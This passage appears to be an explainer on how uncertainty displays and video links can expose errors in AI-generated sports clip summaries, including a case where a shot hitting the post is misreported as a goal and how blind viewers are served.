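Every display except the link can warn of an error only if the model is uncertain. If the striker scores in all ten descriptions, the percentage will be close to 100%, nothing will be orange and the goal will pass both thresholds. A viewer who follows the link can still see the ball hit the post. The link should open the video a second or two before the shot, because the bounce lasts only 0.4 seconds.

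The link needs to be checked separately, because a model can cite the wrong moment as easily as it can invent a goal. Ortiz prompts the model to give the range of frames that supports its answer, and a second model could check those frames before the platform publishes the link. Without such a check, the link could increase people's trust in a false summary, as false links increased trust in Li and Aral's experiment.

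These displays work differently for blind viewers, who may rely on the summary because they can't check the picture. A link helps them only if the soundtrack contains evidence, such as the ball striking the post or the crowd groaning. Orange highlighting is useless if their screen-reading software doesn't announce it, so the summary has to express the doubt in words. Withholding the whole summary is also worse for them, since they can't watch the clip instead. "The striker shoots, but it is unclear whether he scores" keeps the reliable part and gives them a specific question to ask someone who can see the video.
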